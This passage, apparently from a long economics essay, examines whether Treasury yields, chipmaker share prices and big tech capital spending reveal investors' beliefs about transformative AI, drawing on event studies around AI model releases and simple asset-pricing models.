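The correction doesn't account for the choice between two window lengths, but Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value is enough to do so. For all 30 releases, doubling gives 0.078 with the permutation test and 0.16 with the time-shift test, which is suggestive evidence at best. For the 17 releases with earlier forecasts, it gives 0.014 and 0.06, respectively.

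A third test ranks the releases, because a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Over the shorter window, the more the Metaculus date moved earlier, the more the ten-year real yield tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Across all maturities, the corrected p-value is 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlation is only 0.22 and the p-value is 0.441, so the link is strong for a few weeks before other news obscures it.

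If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were less disappointing than the Metaculus date implies. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 faster releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 slower ones. However, almost all of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because that probability has been above 95 percent since the autumn of 2023.

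The 2025 version of the study covered only 15 releases, all from 2023 and 2024, and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. In it, Andrews and Farboodi reported a median fall in yields of more than ten basis points at most maturities. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find rising growth expectations and was "very, very surprised" when yields fell.

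The estimated effect is smaller in the larger sample. In the 2025 version, the average release implied a fall of 0.208 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In the 2026 version, the implied fall is 0.098 points. The two versions also use different methods, so the additional releases may not explain the whole difference. The total across all releases went from 3.1 points to 2.9, although twice as many releases should have roughly doubled it if the effect were a stable response to AI news.

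### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps their numerical parameters secret and sells access to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases between November 2022 and August 2025. He ran a similar regression using windows of 15 trading days either side of each release, with separate effects for the two kinds of model and a constant for the general trend in yields.

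| Change in yield, in basis points | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | −19.5 (<0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (<0.01) |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (<0.01) |
| Ten-year TIPS | −12.4 (0.03) | +6.5 (0.25) | 18.9 (0.02) |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

*From 15 trading days before the release to 15 after it, relative to trend. P-values are in brackets.*

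The estimates don't depend much on the choice of final day. Between the tenth and fifteenth days after a release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower for closed models and 11 to 15 higher for open ones.

The fall in yields around closed releases and the gap between closed and open releases are better established than the rise around open releases. In several of Björkegren's robustness checks, that rise is hard to distinguish from the trend. His p-values are also slightly too small. When he tested his method on fake dates, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 or 92 percent of the time.

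Björkegren finds that the effect of all releases together is close to zero. Weighting his two estimates for the ten-year real yield by the number of releases gives an average fall of about 3 basis points, a quarter of the fall for closed models alone.

The opposite movements in yields after open and closed releases are hard to explain as news about transformative AI, because both kinds of model use similar technology. A better model of either kind should bring a boom or a catastrophe closer. Investors would have to think that open releases make extreme outcomes more likely and closed releases make them less likely. Some AI safety advocates consider open models especially dangerous, since users can remove their safeguards. It is harder to see why a new closed model would reassure investors, unless they care whether open or closed models are ahead.

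Björkegren offers a more ordinary explanation, though he has no direct evidence for it. Open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may need to borrow for computers and staff, which would raise interest rates.

He also finds no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, although that split is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results. Including open models may have obscured a difference. Among closed models alone, yields seem to fall more when the forecast moves earlier, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, bringing it to 44 dates, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but with less statistical significance.

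Besides licensing, Björkegren tried dividing the releases by the models' scores, their distance from the best available model, and whether open models came from China, but none of these explained the movements consistently. Trying several divisions of a small sample can make one look important by chance. A p-value below 0.01 makes that less likely for licensing, but the result needs testing on releases after August 2025.

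### Testing whether government debt became safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth would make Treasuries safer. Of the models in which good news about AI lowers yields, this is the only one Andrews and Farboodi could test against other market prices.

Kung and colleagues report that the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 AI model releases, and by 9.0 in a fifteen-day window. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth corresponds to a change of 70 basis points. On that estimate, a fall of 9 basis points would require investors to expect 0.013 points more growth, and thirty such falls would require about 0.4 points. Investors could plausibly have revised their forecasts by that much in three years.

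If AI news made government debt safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi looked at five-year credit default swaps, which provide this insurance. Their prices mostly moved as they did around the fake dates, except for some unusual movements early in the window for releases with earlier forecasts. Five-year Treasury yields did fall, so the swaps' short term doesn't explain the result.

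This test is weaker than it looks because default insurance doesn't cover what lenders lose when a government lets inflation erode its debt. Kung and colleagues attribute much of the fall they predict to lower expected inflation. The test is more informative about inflation-linked bonds, because inflation doesn't erode their payments.

Corporate bonds provide another test. If good news about AI made Treasuries safer but not companies, it should have widened the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. The gap narrowed slightly, but not significantly, around the 17 faster releases and widened significantly around the 13 slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi caution that AI news may also change the default risk of companies that have borrowed heavily to invest in AI, which could hide a change in the safety of Treasuries.

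The inflation rates implied by bond prices also fit the fiscal argument poorly. Kung and colleagues expect these rates to fall on good news. Andrews and Farboodi find that they fell at all maturities around the slower releases, but only at longer maturities around the faster ones, where the declines were barely significant.

The fiscal argument might help explain why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. According to Kung and colleagues, an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of government debt by 108 percent, while a point less would lower it by only 87 percent. Greater uncertainty about growth therefore makes the debt more valuable on average. A release that disappointed forecasters could still lower yields if it left investors less sure how much AI would eventually raise growth.

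### Taking the falls literally

Andrews and Farboodi also translate their results into beliefs, using a simplified version of the standard model. They look at forward rates for the period between ten and twenty years ahead. Leaving out everything unrelated to AI, the forward rate for n years starting a decade from now is

f = ρ − ln(1 − δ) + γμ − ½γ²nσ²

where δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes money useless, μ is AI's effect on annual growth and σ² is the uncertainty about that effect. A change in δ or μ moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty moves the longer ones more, because a growth rate that might be too high or too low matters more the longer it lasts.

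Forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, relative to other dates, and the fall was almost the same at shorter and longer maturities. A fall at least that large appeared in 1.3 percent of the sets of fake release dates. In the model, this means that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, lowered their expected annual growth by 0.049 points (with γ = 2), or did some of each. Over 30 releases, the totals are 2.93 points for the yearly chance or 1.47 points for growth.

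The first total is too large if investors initially assigned transformative AI a low probability. A ten percent chance over ten years is an annual probability of about 1.05%, so each release would remove almost a tenth of that initial probability. It would have reached zero at the eleventh release, Grok 1.5 in May 2024, with 19 releases still to come.

For the yearly chance to fall by 2.93 points without going below zero, it must have started at 2.93 percent or more. Over a decade, that compounds to

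1 − (1 − 0.0293)¹⁰ = 0.26

So in late 2022 investors must have put the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance at at least 26 percent per decade. If they still put it at ten percent per decade after the last release, they must have started at 33 percent.

These chances also apply to a later decade, ten to twenty years after the releases, or roughly the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s. They indicate the chance by the end of 2036 only if investors expect the risk to be about the same in both decades.

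The level of real yields makes such a high starting belief hard to accept. A yearly chance of 2.93 percent adds about three percentage points to forward rates. At the end of 2022, ten-year and 30-year real yields were both about 1.6 percent, so the forward rate beyond the tenth year was also about 1.6 percent. Without that addition, it would have been about −1.4 percent, far below nearly every estimate of the neutral rate. By February 2026, the forward rate was about 2.9 percent. If investors had dropped the belief entirely by then, the rate without AI must have risen by more than four percentage points in just over three years, far more than estimates of the neutral rate moved.

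It is also hard to believe that the releases lowered expected growth by 1.47 points, which would cut a 2 percent forecast to about half a percent. With γ = 1 the fall is 2.93 points, which would mean investors expected the economy to shrink. Yet neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved in any consistent way around the same releases.

Adding up 30 estimates also adds up their errors. If the true effect is half the estimated 0.098 points, which is well within the margin of error, the required starting belief falls from 26 to 14 percent per decade. Including open models would lower it further. But investors who use information well shouldn't revise their beliefs in the same direction after every release, because they would learn to expect the revisions. A total of nearly three points suggests that the model's interpretation of the yields is wrong or that the effect was overestimated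 by chance.

Andrews and Farboodi have separate evidence that a falling chance of extinction is not the whole explanation. News about extinction changes the value of any two payments due on the same date by the same proportion, so it cannot change the price of an ordinary Treasury relative to an inflation-linked one with the same maturity. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, probably because investors expected less inflation. This shows that something else moved ordinary yields. A lower chance of extinction could still have caused the whole fall in real yields, since a change in expected inflation could account for the shift in relative prices by itself.

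### Crowded dates and early moves

The release dates are so close together that the study has few ordinary days for comparison. All but about ten trading days in 2025 were within 15 trading days of a release, and that year supplies more than half the release dates. The regression can separate the overlapping effects only if they add up and every release has the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi consider this approach imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

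The 30 releases also provide less evidence than 30 independent events would, because their windows overlap. Only 25 separate windows of 30 trading days, or 12 of 60, fit in the roughly 760 trading days between the first release and the last. With 12 windows, the typical error in the average change in the ten-year real yield is about 11 basis points, as large as the effect. This is probably why the evidence weakens when Andrews and Farboodi use the 60-day window.

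They checked whether a few unusual dates produced the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into Treasuries. No matter which one, two or three dates they dropped, yields still fell around the releases with earlier forecasts, though dropping some pairs or trios made the fall statistically insignificant. Controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news made little difference at longer maturities.

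Companies might also happen to release models when yields tend to fall for another reason. For decades, for example, ten-year real yields have tended to fall around Federal Reserve meetings. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew fake release dates only from Fed meeting dates, then repeated the exercise with the dates of technology conferences, Treasury auctions, and inflation, employment and retail sales reports. The falls around the 17 faster releases remained significant at long maturities.

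The timing within the window is harder to explain, because yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some information does leak. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But it seems unlikely that what these few testers knew could move one of the world's largest markets three weeks ahead. Björkegren notes that bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, began to expect the release of GPT-5 only four days beforehand, although hints about how good it would be had circulated for months.

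Björkegren's daily estimates for closed models are more encouraging. The ten-year real yield had fallen 5.6 basis points by two days before the release. It fell another 6.2 over the next three trading days, which include the release, and ended the window at almost the same level, so about half of the total fall came in three of the 31 days. An average over 24 releases should ordinarily fluctuate by about 2 basis points over three days, or somewhat more if markets were unusually volatile. This suggests that investors reacted to the releases, although the evidence would be more convincing if someone had chosen the three-day window before seeing the data. Kung and colleagues found a similar fall of 6.6 basis points in three days, but their releases largely overlap with his, so this is not independent confirmation.

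### What investors were reacting to

Together, these results make it fairly likely that bond investors pay attention to new AI models. That weakens the objection that low real yields are uninformative because traders have never thought about AI. But traders can pay attention to AI without having a view on whether it will transform the world by 2036.

Some of the reaction probably reflected expectations about the next few years. Around the 17 faster releases, inflation-linked yields fell most at the shortest maturities, which start at two years. In the standard model, news about a boom in the 2030s should leave a two-year yield unchanged. Investors may have expected weaker hiring, lower inflation or looser policy from the Fed. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that fear of job losses could explain the falling yields in the 2025 version, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for this.

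Even if the whole reaction in yields concerned extinction, it would provide little evidence of how likely investors thought extinction was, because comparing yields before and after a release mainly measures the change in that belief. A fall of 10 basis points in the ten-year yield requires a starting chance of at least 1 percent, since the chance can't fall below zero, but it is compatible with almost any higher figure. If a release lowers investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by one percentage point, the yield falls by 10.5 basis points when the estimate started at 5 percent and by 11.7 when it started at 15 percent. Measuring that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 releases, using separate windows of 30 trading days, and the analyst would also need to know that each release had changed investors' estimate by exactly one point.

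## Whether rates can tell five percent from fifteen

An event study measures changes in investors' beliefs. To find out whether investors give transformative AI a 5 percent or a 15 percent chance by the end of 2036, an analyst has to use the level of the ten-year real yield and allow for her uncertainty about the baseline. If her estimate of the baseline is typically wrong by 100 basis points, even a yield that exactly matches what she would expect under one of the two beliefs favours that belief by less than two to one.

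### Weighing a single yield

Suppose that

yield = baseline + effect of the belief

and that errors in the analyst's baseline estimate follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. She subtracts her estimate from the yield and is left with a remainder, x. In the extinction case, x should be around 51 basis points if investors believe in a 5 percent chance and around 163 if they believe in a 15 percent chance.

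The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable x is under one belief than under the other. With bell-curve errors, the ratio in favour of 15 percent is

exp[D(x − m)/s²]

where D is the distance between the two predictions and m is the point halfway between them. If x lands exactly on the prediction for 15 percent, the ratio becomes exp(D²/2s²). The two predictions are 111 basis points apart before rounding, so an error of 100 gives exp(0.616), or 1.85. An analyst who started with even odds should now be 65 percent confident that investors believe in the higher chance. In the growth case with γ = 1, the predictions are only 73 basis points apart. The ratio is then 1.3 and her confidence rises to 57 percent.

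| Standard error of the baseline, in basis points | 5% against 15%, extinction | 5% against 15%, growth | Zero against 10%, extinction | Zero against 10%, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.75 (92%) | 2.90 (74%) | 9.07 (90%) | 2.66 (73%) |
| 75 | 2.99 (75%) | 1.61 (62%) | 2.66 (73%) | 1.55 (61%) |
| 100 | 1.85 (65%) | 1.31 (57%) | 1.74 (63%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| 200 | 1.17 (54%) | 1.07 (52%) | 1.15 (53%) | 1.06 (52%) |

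*Likelihood ratio in favour of a belief when the yield is exactly where that belief would put it. In brackets is the confidence of an analyst who started at even odds. The growth columns use γ = 1.*

The disagreement between models of the neutral rate and the term premium suggested an error of 53 to 115 basis points, with 75 as a reasonable middle value. A likelihood ratio of ten, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 91 percent, requires an error of at most about 52 basis points in the extinction case and 34 in the growth case. The lowest estimate of the error roughly meets the requirement for extinction but is much too large for growth.

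In the last two columns, yields differ slightly less between a zero and a 10 percent chance than between a 5 and a 15 percent chance. An analyst who can't tell 5 percent from 15 percent therefore can't tell whether investors assign transformative AI a 10 percent chance or none.

The ratio is also for a fairly lucky case, in which the baseline estimate is right. With an error of 100 basis points, an analyst who picks the belief closer to x will pick the wrong one 29 percent of the time in the extinction case and 36 percent of the time in the growth case. Checking the yield again next week doesn't help much, because she will subtract nearly the same mistaken baseline. She would need about four readings with independent errors to reach ten to one in the extinction case, and about nine in the growth case.

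The actual yield shows how weak this kind of evidence is. On 23 November 2026, the ten-year real yield was 2.78 percent, which is 78 basis points above the middle of the rough range for the baseline, 2 percent. With an error of 100 basis points, this gap favours a 5 percent chance of extinction over a 15 percent chance by 1.4 to one. In the growth case, it favours 15 percent over 5 percent, but only by 1.06 to one. With a baseline of 1.5 percent, which is just as defensible, the yield would favour the 15 percent chance of extinction instead, by about 1.3 to one.

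### Beliefs that are too large to hide

Bond yields are much better evidence against strong beliefs. A 25 percent chance of extinction by the end of 2036 would add 288 basis points to the ten-year yield, and a 50 percent chance would add 693. To attribute these beliefs to investors, an analyst would have to accept that the yield of 2.78 percent would be -0.10 percent without the extinction risk in the first case and -4.15 percent in the second.

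| Chance by end of 2036 | Rise in yield, extinction | Baseline required | Rise in yield, growth (γ = 1) | Baseline required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 1.73% | 70 | 2.08% |
| 25% | 288 | −0.10% | 188 | 0.90% |
| 50% | 693 | −4.15% | 439 | −1.61% |

For markets to believe in a 50 percent chance of extinction, the baseline rate would have to be minus 4 percent, which is absurd. If the best estimate of the baseline is 2 percent, with an error of 100 basis points, the yield favours no belief in transformative AI over that belief by more than a hundred million to one. That ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, but doubling the error to 200 basis points still leaves a ratio of about 100. The original argument by Chow and colleagues therefore holds up well against a probability as high as 50 percent.

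A belief in a 25 percent chance is harder to dismiss. The yield favours no belief over a 25 percent chance of extinction by 6.7 to one, but over a 25 percent chance of 30 percent growth by only 1.4 to one. A baseline of 0.9 percent is at the low end of what economists might accept. Even a baseline slightly below zero has a partial precedent, since the ten-year real yield was below minus 1 percent in 2021, though the Federal Reserve was then holding its policy rate near zero and buying bonds.

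These rejections also assume that the standard model is right. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that bond yields don't respond to beliefs about AI at all, perhaps because traders see no profit in acting on them. Then even if investors put the chance of extinction at 50 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that yields would look the same as if they had no such belief. So the likelihood ratio against the 50 percent belief can't exceed five to one, however low the yield is. If the chance that the model fails in this way is 10 percent, the limit is ten to one. A more precise baseline would not raise either limit.

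The model could also fail if bondholders expect to be poorer in enough of the AI futures. The yield might then stay unchanged even if they put the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, Maresca advises caution for a similar reason about reading long-term yields as a signal of such beliefs. Investors might also expect something else, such as a long recession, to lower the baseline at the same time. A drop of half a percentage point could hide a 5 percent chance, but hiding a 50 percent chance would take a drop of several points.

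### Changes over a month, a year and five years

Comparing yields at two dates, as an event study does, removes any constant error in the baseline. Over longer periods, though, the analyst has to allow for how much the baseline moves. Between 2003 and 2024, the ten-year real yield typically changed by 18.5 basis points in a month, 75 in a year and 116 in five years.

Suppose investors raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 to 15 percent, and nothing else moves yields. If they do so within a month, the yield rises by six times its usual monthly change. An analyst would certainly notice, though she would still have to rule out a panic like that of autumn 2008. If investors take a year, the rise favours a change in belief over no change by about three to one. If they take five years, the ratio falls to 1.6, below the 1.85 she gets from the level of the yield with an error of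 100. For growth, the ratios are 1.6 over one year and 1.2 over five.

Changes in real interest rates are a better guide than their levels if investors revise their beliefs suddenly, but no better if they revise them gradually. A dramatic public demonstration of AI, or an accident, could cause a sudden revision, while steady progress would be more likely to cause a gradual one.

An analyst can filter out some unrelated news by counting only the days on which investors probably learned something about AI. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in their four market-based estimates of the neutral rate over three-day windows around AI model releases in the first half of the 2020s. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in those windows, even though they rose overall during the period. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen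 and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

If a fall of that size reflected only the chance of extinction, it would mean investors had lowered their estimate from ten percent to about seven or eight. But the total could easily be due to chance. Thirty windows of three days contain 90 trading days, and the ten-year real yield typically changes by about 47 basis points over 90 days. Estimates of the neutral rate move somewhat less. The method also assumes that investors learn about AI mainly from releases, so it misses those who change their minds after reading a research paper or a forecast of data centre spending.

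### The shape of the forward curve

A steady chance of extinction raises every forward rate by the same amount, and so does a higher baseline rate. Comparing short and long maturities can't separate the two, so the shape of the curve is no evidence of whether investors see a steady 5 percent or 15 percent chance.

A steady chance of a boom does change the shape of the real yield curve, because a boom takes time to make people rich. With γ = 1, a 15 percent chance would make the gap between one-year and ten-year real yields 59 basis points wider than a 5 percent chance would. But this gap also moves when investors revise their expectations about the Fed's next few decisions, and the 59-basis-point signal is smaller than the 73 basis points the analyst started with.

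The shape of the yield curve is more useful for testing a belief that danger is concentrated in certain years. Suppose investors see a ten percent chance of extinction between late 2031 and late 2036, and none before or after. The forward rate for those five years should then be 211 basis points higher than without that risk, and the rates before and after should be unchanged. In late November 2026, real yields implied rates of about 2.6 percent for the first five years, 3.0 percent for the next five and 3.4 percent for the twenty after that. The middle rate was almost exactly halfway between the other two. Anyone who thinks it included 211 basis points for extinction risk would also have to think that the three rates would be 2.6, 0.9 and 3.4 percent without AI.

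In the growth case, the belief would add about 96 basis points to the middle rate and 29 to the later one, so the rates without AI would be 2.6, 2.0 and 3.1 percent. That pattern is also odd, but bond markets sometimes produce odd patterns. This test assumes that the baseline would change smoothly from one period to the next, which is easier to defend than an assumption about its level. Its weakness is that few people are likely to hold the belief it tests, since anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 2036 presumably thinks it might do so in 2037.

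Andrews and Farboodi also had to assume, to interpret forward rates, that the size of AI's effect on growth is unrelated to the date of an extreme event. They doubt that this is exactly true, since more effective AI would probably bring that date closer.

### Other countries' bonds

Extinction would make a British or Canadian bond as useless as an American one. If investors everywhere hold the same belief about that risk, real yields should rise by the same amount in every country, and an analyst could average yields from several countries to reduce the error in the baseline.

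How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If the error in each of N countries has a standard deviation of 100 basis points, and any two of them have a correlation of c, the error in the average is

100 × √[(1 + (N − 1)c)/N]

With five countries and independent errors, the combined error is 45 basis points, and the likelihood ratio between 5 and 15 percent rises to about 22 in the extinction case. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the combined error falls only to 87 basis points, and the ratio is 2.3 in the extinction case and 1.4 in the growth case. Adding more countries at that correlation hardly helps, because the error they all share is 84 basis points. Even with an unlimited number of countries, a ratio of ten in the extinction case would require a correlation below about 0.27.

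The true correlation is probably well above that. Capital moves between countries, so a worldwide change in saving or investment affects the baseline everywhere, and long-term yields in Britain, Germany and Japan have recently risen along with American ones. Economists also estimate neutral rates for different countries with similar methods, which may share the same faults.

Averaging also requires the belief to have a similar effect in each country. That is reasonable for extinction but doubtful for a boom, which might enrich Americans years before it enriched anyone else. The bonds must also be comparable, but payments on British inflation-linked gilts follow a different price index. Subtracting one country's yield from another's would remove the shared error, but it would also remove the shared effect of the belief.

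### Chipmakers' shares

Share prices are attractive as evidence because a boom could multiply some companies' profits, whereas it can only make a bond's payment less valuable. But in an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that trying to extract AI timelines from share prices is futile. Besides the problems of extinction and rising interest rates, they point out that AI companies might not keep the profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and a government might nationalise any company that built transformative AI. The company might also be privately held, as OpenAI was.

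One reader of the appendix suggested comparing the share prices of chipmakers with the whole stock market instead. Interest rates affect both, so the comparison avoids the problem they cause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar suggestion in 2023. They expected that if investors took a good outcome seriously, there would be a wide gap between the prices of companies that AI helps and those of companies it replaces. They thought prices at the time looked normal.

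A small calculation shows what the comparison can reveal. Suppose there is a ten percent chance of a boom and γ = 1. A dollar of profit in the boom is then worth less in exact proportion to how much richer people have become, so a company whose profits merely keep pace with the economy gains nothing from the prospect. But if a chipmaker's share of the economy would be five times as large in the boom as without it, its price relative to the market should be

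0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

times what it would be if nobody expected a boom. That is a 40 percent premium, compared with 20 percent for a 5 percent chance and 60 percent for a 15 percent chance. These differences are large enough to see. The trouble is that the same 40 percent premium could come from a 5 percent chance of a boom in which the chipmaker's share grows ninefold, or from a 20 percent chance of one in which it triples. It could also come from good prospects for selling chips over the next three years with no boom at all.

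So the analyst has exchanged uncertainty about the baseline interest rate for uncertainty about who would profit. Two comments on the appendix show how hard it is to estimate those profits. One reader calculated that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI could be worth $1 trillion, about 60 percent of Microsoft's value. This assumed that the market would value a rumoured maximum of $105 billion in revenue at about ten times that amount, the multiple it then applied to Microsoft's own revenue. Another reader pointed out that the multiple applies to yearly revenue, so the answer should be divided by the number of years over which the money would arrive. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1 percent when it announced the deal.

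Fear of extinction would leave relative share prices unchanged, so they might still be useful alongside bond yields. If real yields rose sharply while chipmakers' shares did no better than the market, fear of extinction would be a more likely explanation than hope of a boom, provided investors thought chipmakers would profit from a boom.

### What companies are building

Investment is harder to dismiss as mere talk. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer beliefs about AI from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together these companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expect to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending.

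In their model, a company adds servers until the last one just earns its required return of 15 percent a year plus the 25 percent that it loses in value. If AI becomes F times as productive, the companies want F times as much capital. Before 2024 they seemed to be replacing what wore out, so $155 billion of spending at 25 percent depreciation implies a stock of $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, and it has to pay both for the larger stock and for four years of replacements:

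2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + F − 1 + 0.75F)

This gives F = 2.7. The companies are behaving as if the productivity of the AI sector has nearly tripled.

The spending figure for the final year, $1,090 billion in 2027, is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the companies has published a forecast for that year. If the companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, F would be 2.4. Calculated separately for each company, F ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The result also depends on managers being right on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for a market that only one can win. They add that cautious managers might be investing too little.

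This productivity gain has supposedly already happened, so it doesn't give the probability of any future event. Wachter and Wachter separately assume a 50 percent chance of another gain of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it from the investment data.

| Further gains in 2029 and 2030 | Assumed probability | GDP added by 2030 | Rise in risk-free rate, γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 6 |
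|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 47 | 37 | 26 |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 91 | 55 | 26 |
| AI eventually makes up the whole economy | – | – | 195 | 53 | 8 |

*Increases in basis points, calculated from the rates Wachter and Wachter report. All rows assume a 4 percent chance each year of a further gain after 2030.*

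Their "singularity" would add about 8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, which would be extraordinary but much less than growth of 30 percent.

The interest rates are the most relevant results in the table. A 4 percent chance each year is about a one in three chance per decade. In the last row, each gain nearly doubles consumption, yet with γ = 3 the prospect raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. Wachter and Wachter think lower default risk could offset another 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in actual Treasury yields. An analyst who saw such a small increase would be unlikely to guess how probable investors thought the gains were.

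Higher risk aversion reduces the effect in Wachter and Wachter's model but increases it in the standard one. The standard model uses γ for both people's dislike of risk and their reluctance to consume much more in one year than another. Wachter and Wachter separate the two and hold the second at its value when γ is 1. A higher γ then only makes people save more against uncertainty, which cancels most of the effect of faster expected growth. An analyst therefore needs to know both of these investor preferences to turn a yield into a probability.

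The 4 percent comes from the stock market. The dividend yield of the S&P 500 was about 1 percent in May 2026, and Wachter and Wachter take investors' required real return to be 8 percent, so they conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance each year of multiplying productivity by 2.7 produces that growth, since 0.04 × 1.7 is about 0.07. They attribute all expected dividend growth to AI. If 2 points of it would have happened anyway, the chance falls to 3 percent. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with their model of interest rates, in which the value of the market relative to consumption is the same whatever the chance of a boom, so that chance couldn't be inferred from share valuations.

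Investment is a poor guide to a modest chance of transformative AI in the 2030s, because servers wear out quickly. A company has little reason to buy one today for a boom that might come in 2035. In Wachter and Wachter's simplest model, investment depends only on current productivity and the chance of a gain in the coming year. If investors see a 5 percent chance by the end of 2036, and the risk is the same each year, the chance in the coming year is about 0.5 percent. If they see a 15 percent chance, it is about 1.6 percent. For another gain of the same size, the companies would want only about 1.5 percent more capital in the second case than in the first, or roughly $25 billion on a stock of $1.7 trillion.

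Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI sector's output would grow about 22-fold in the future described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If the productivity gain were that large, the companies would want about 11 percent more capital with a 15 percent chance than with a 5 percent one. Buildings and power plants also last longer than servers and take years to build, so spending on them could reveal more about beliefs over a decade. But 11 percent of $1.7 trillion is less than $200 billion, and the companies plan to spend about $370 billion more in 2026 than in 2025.
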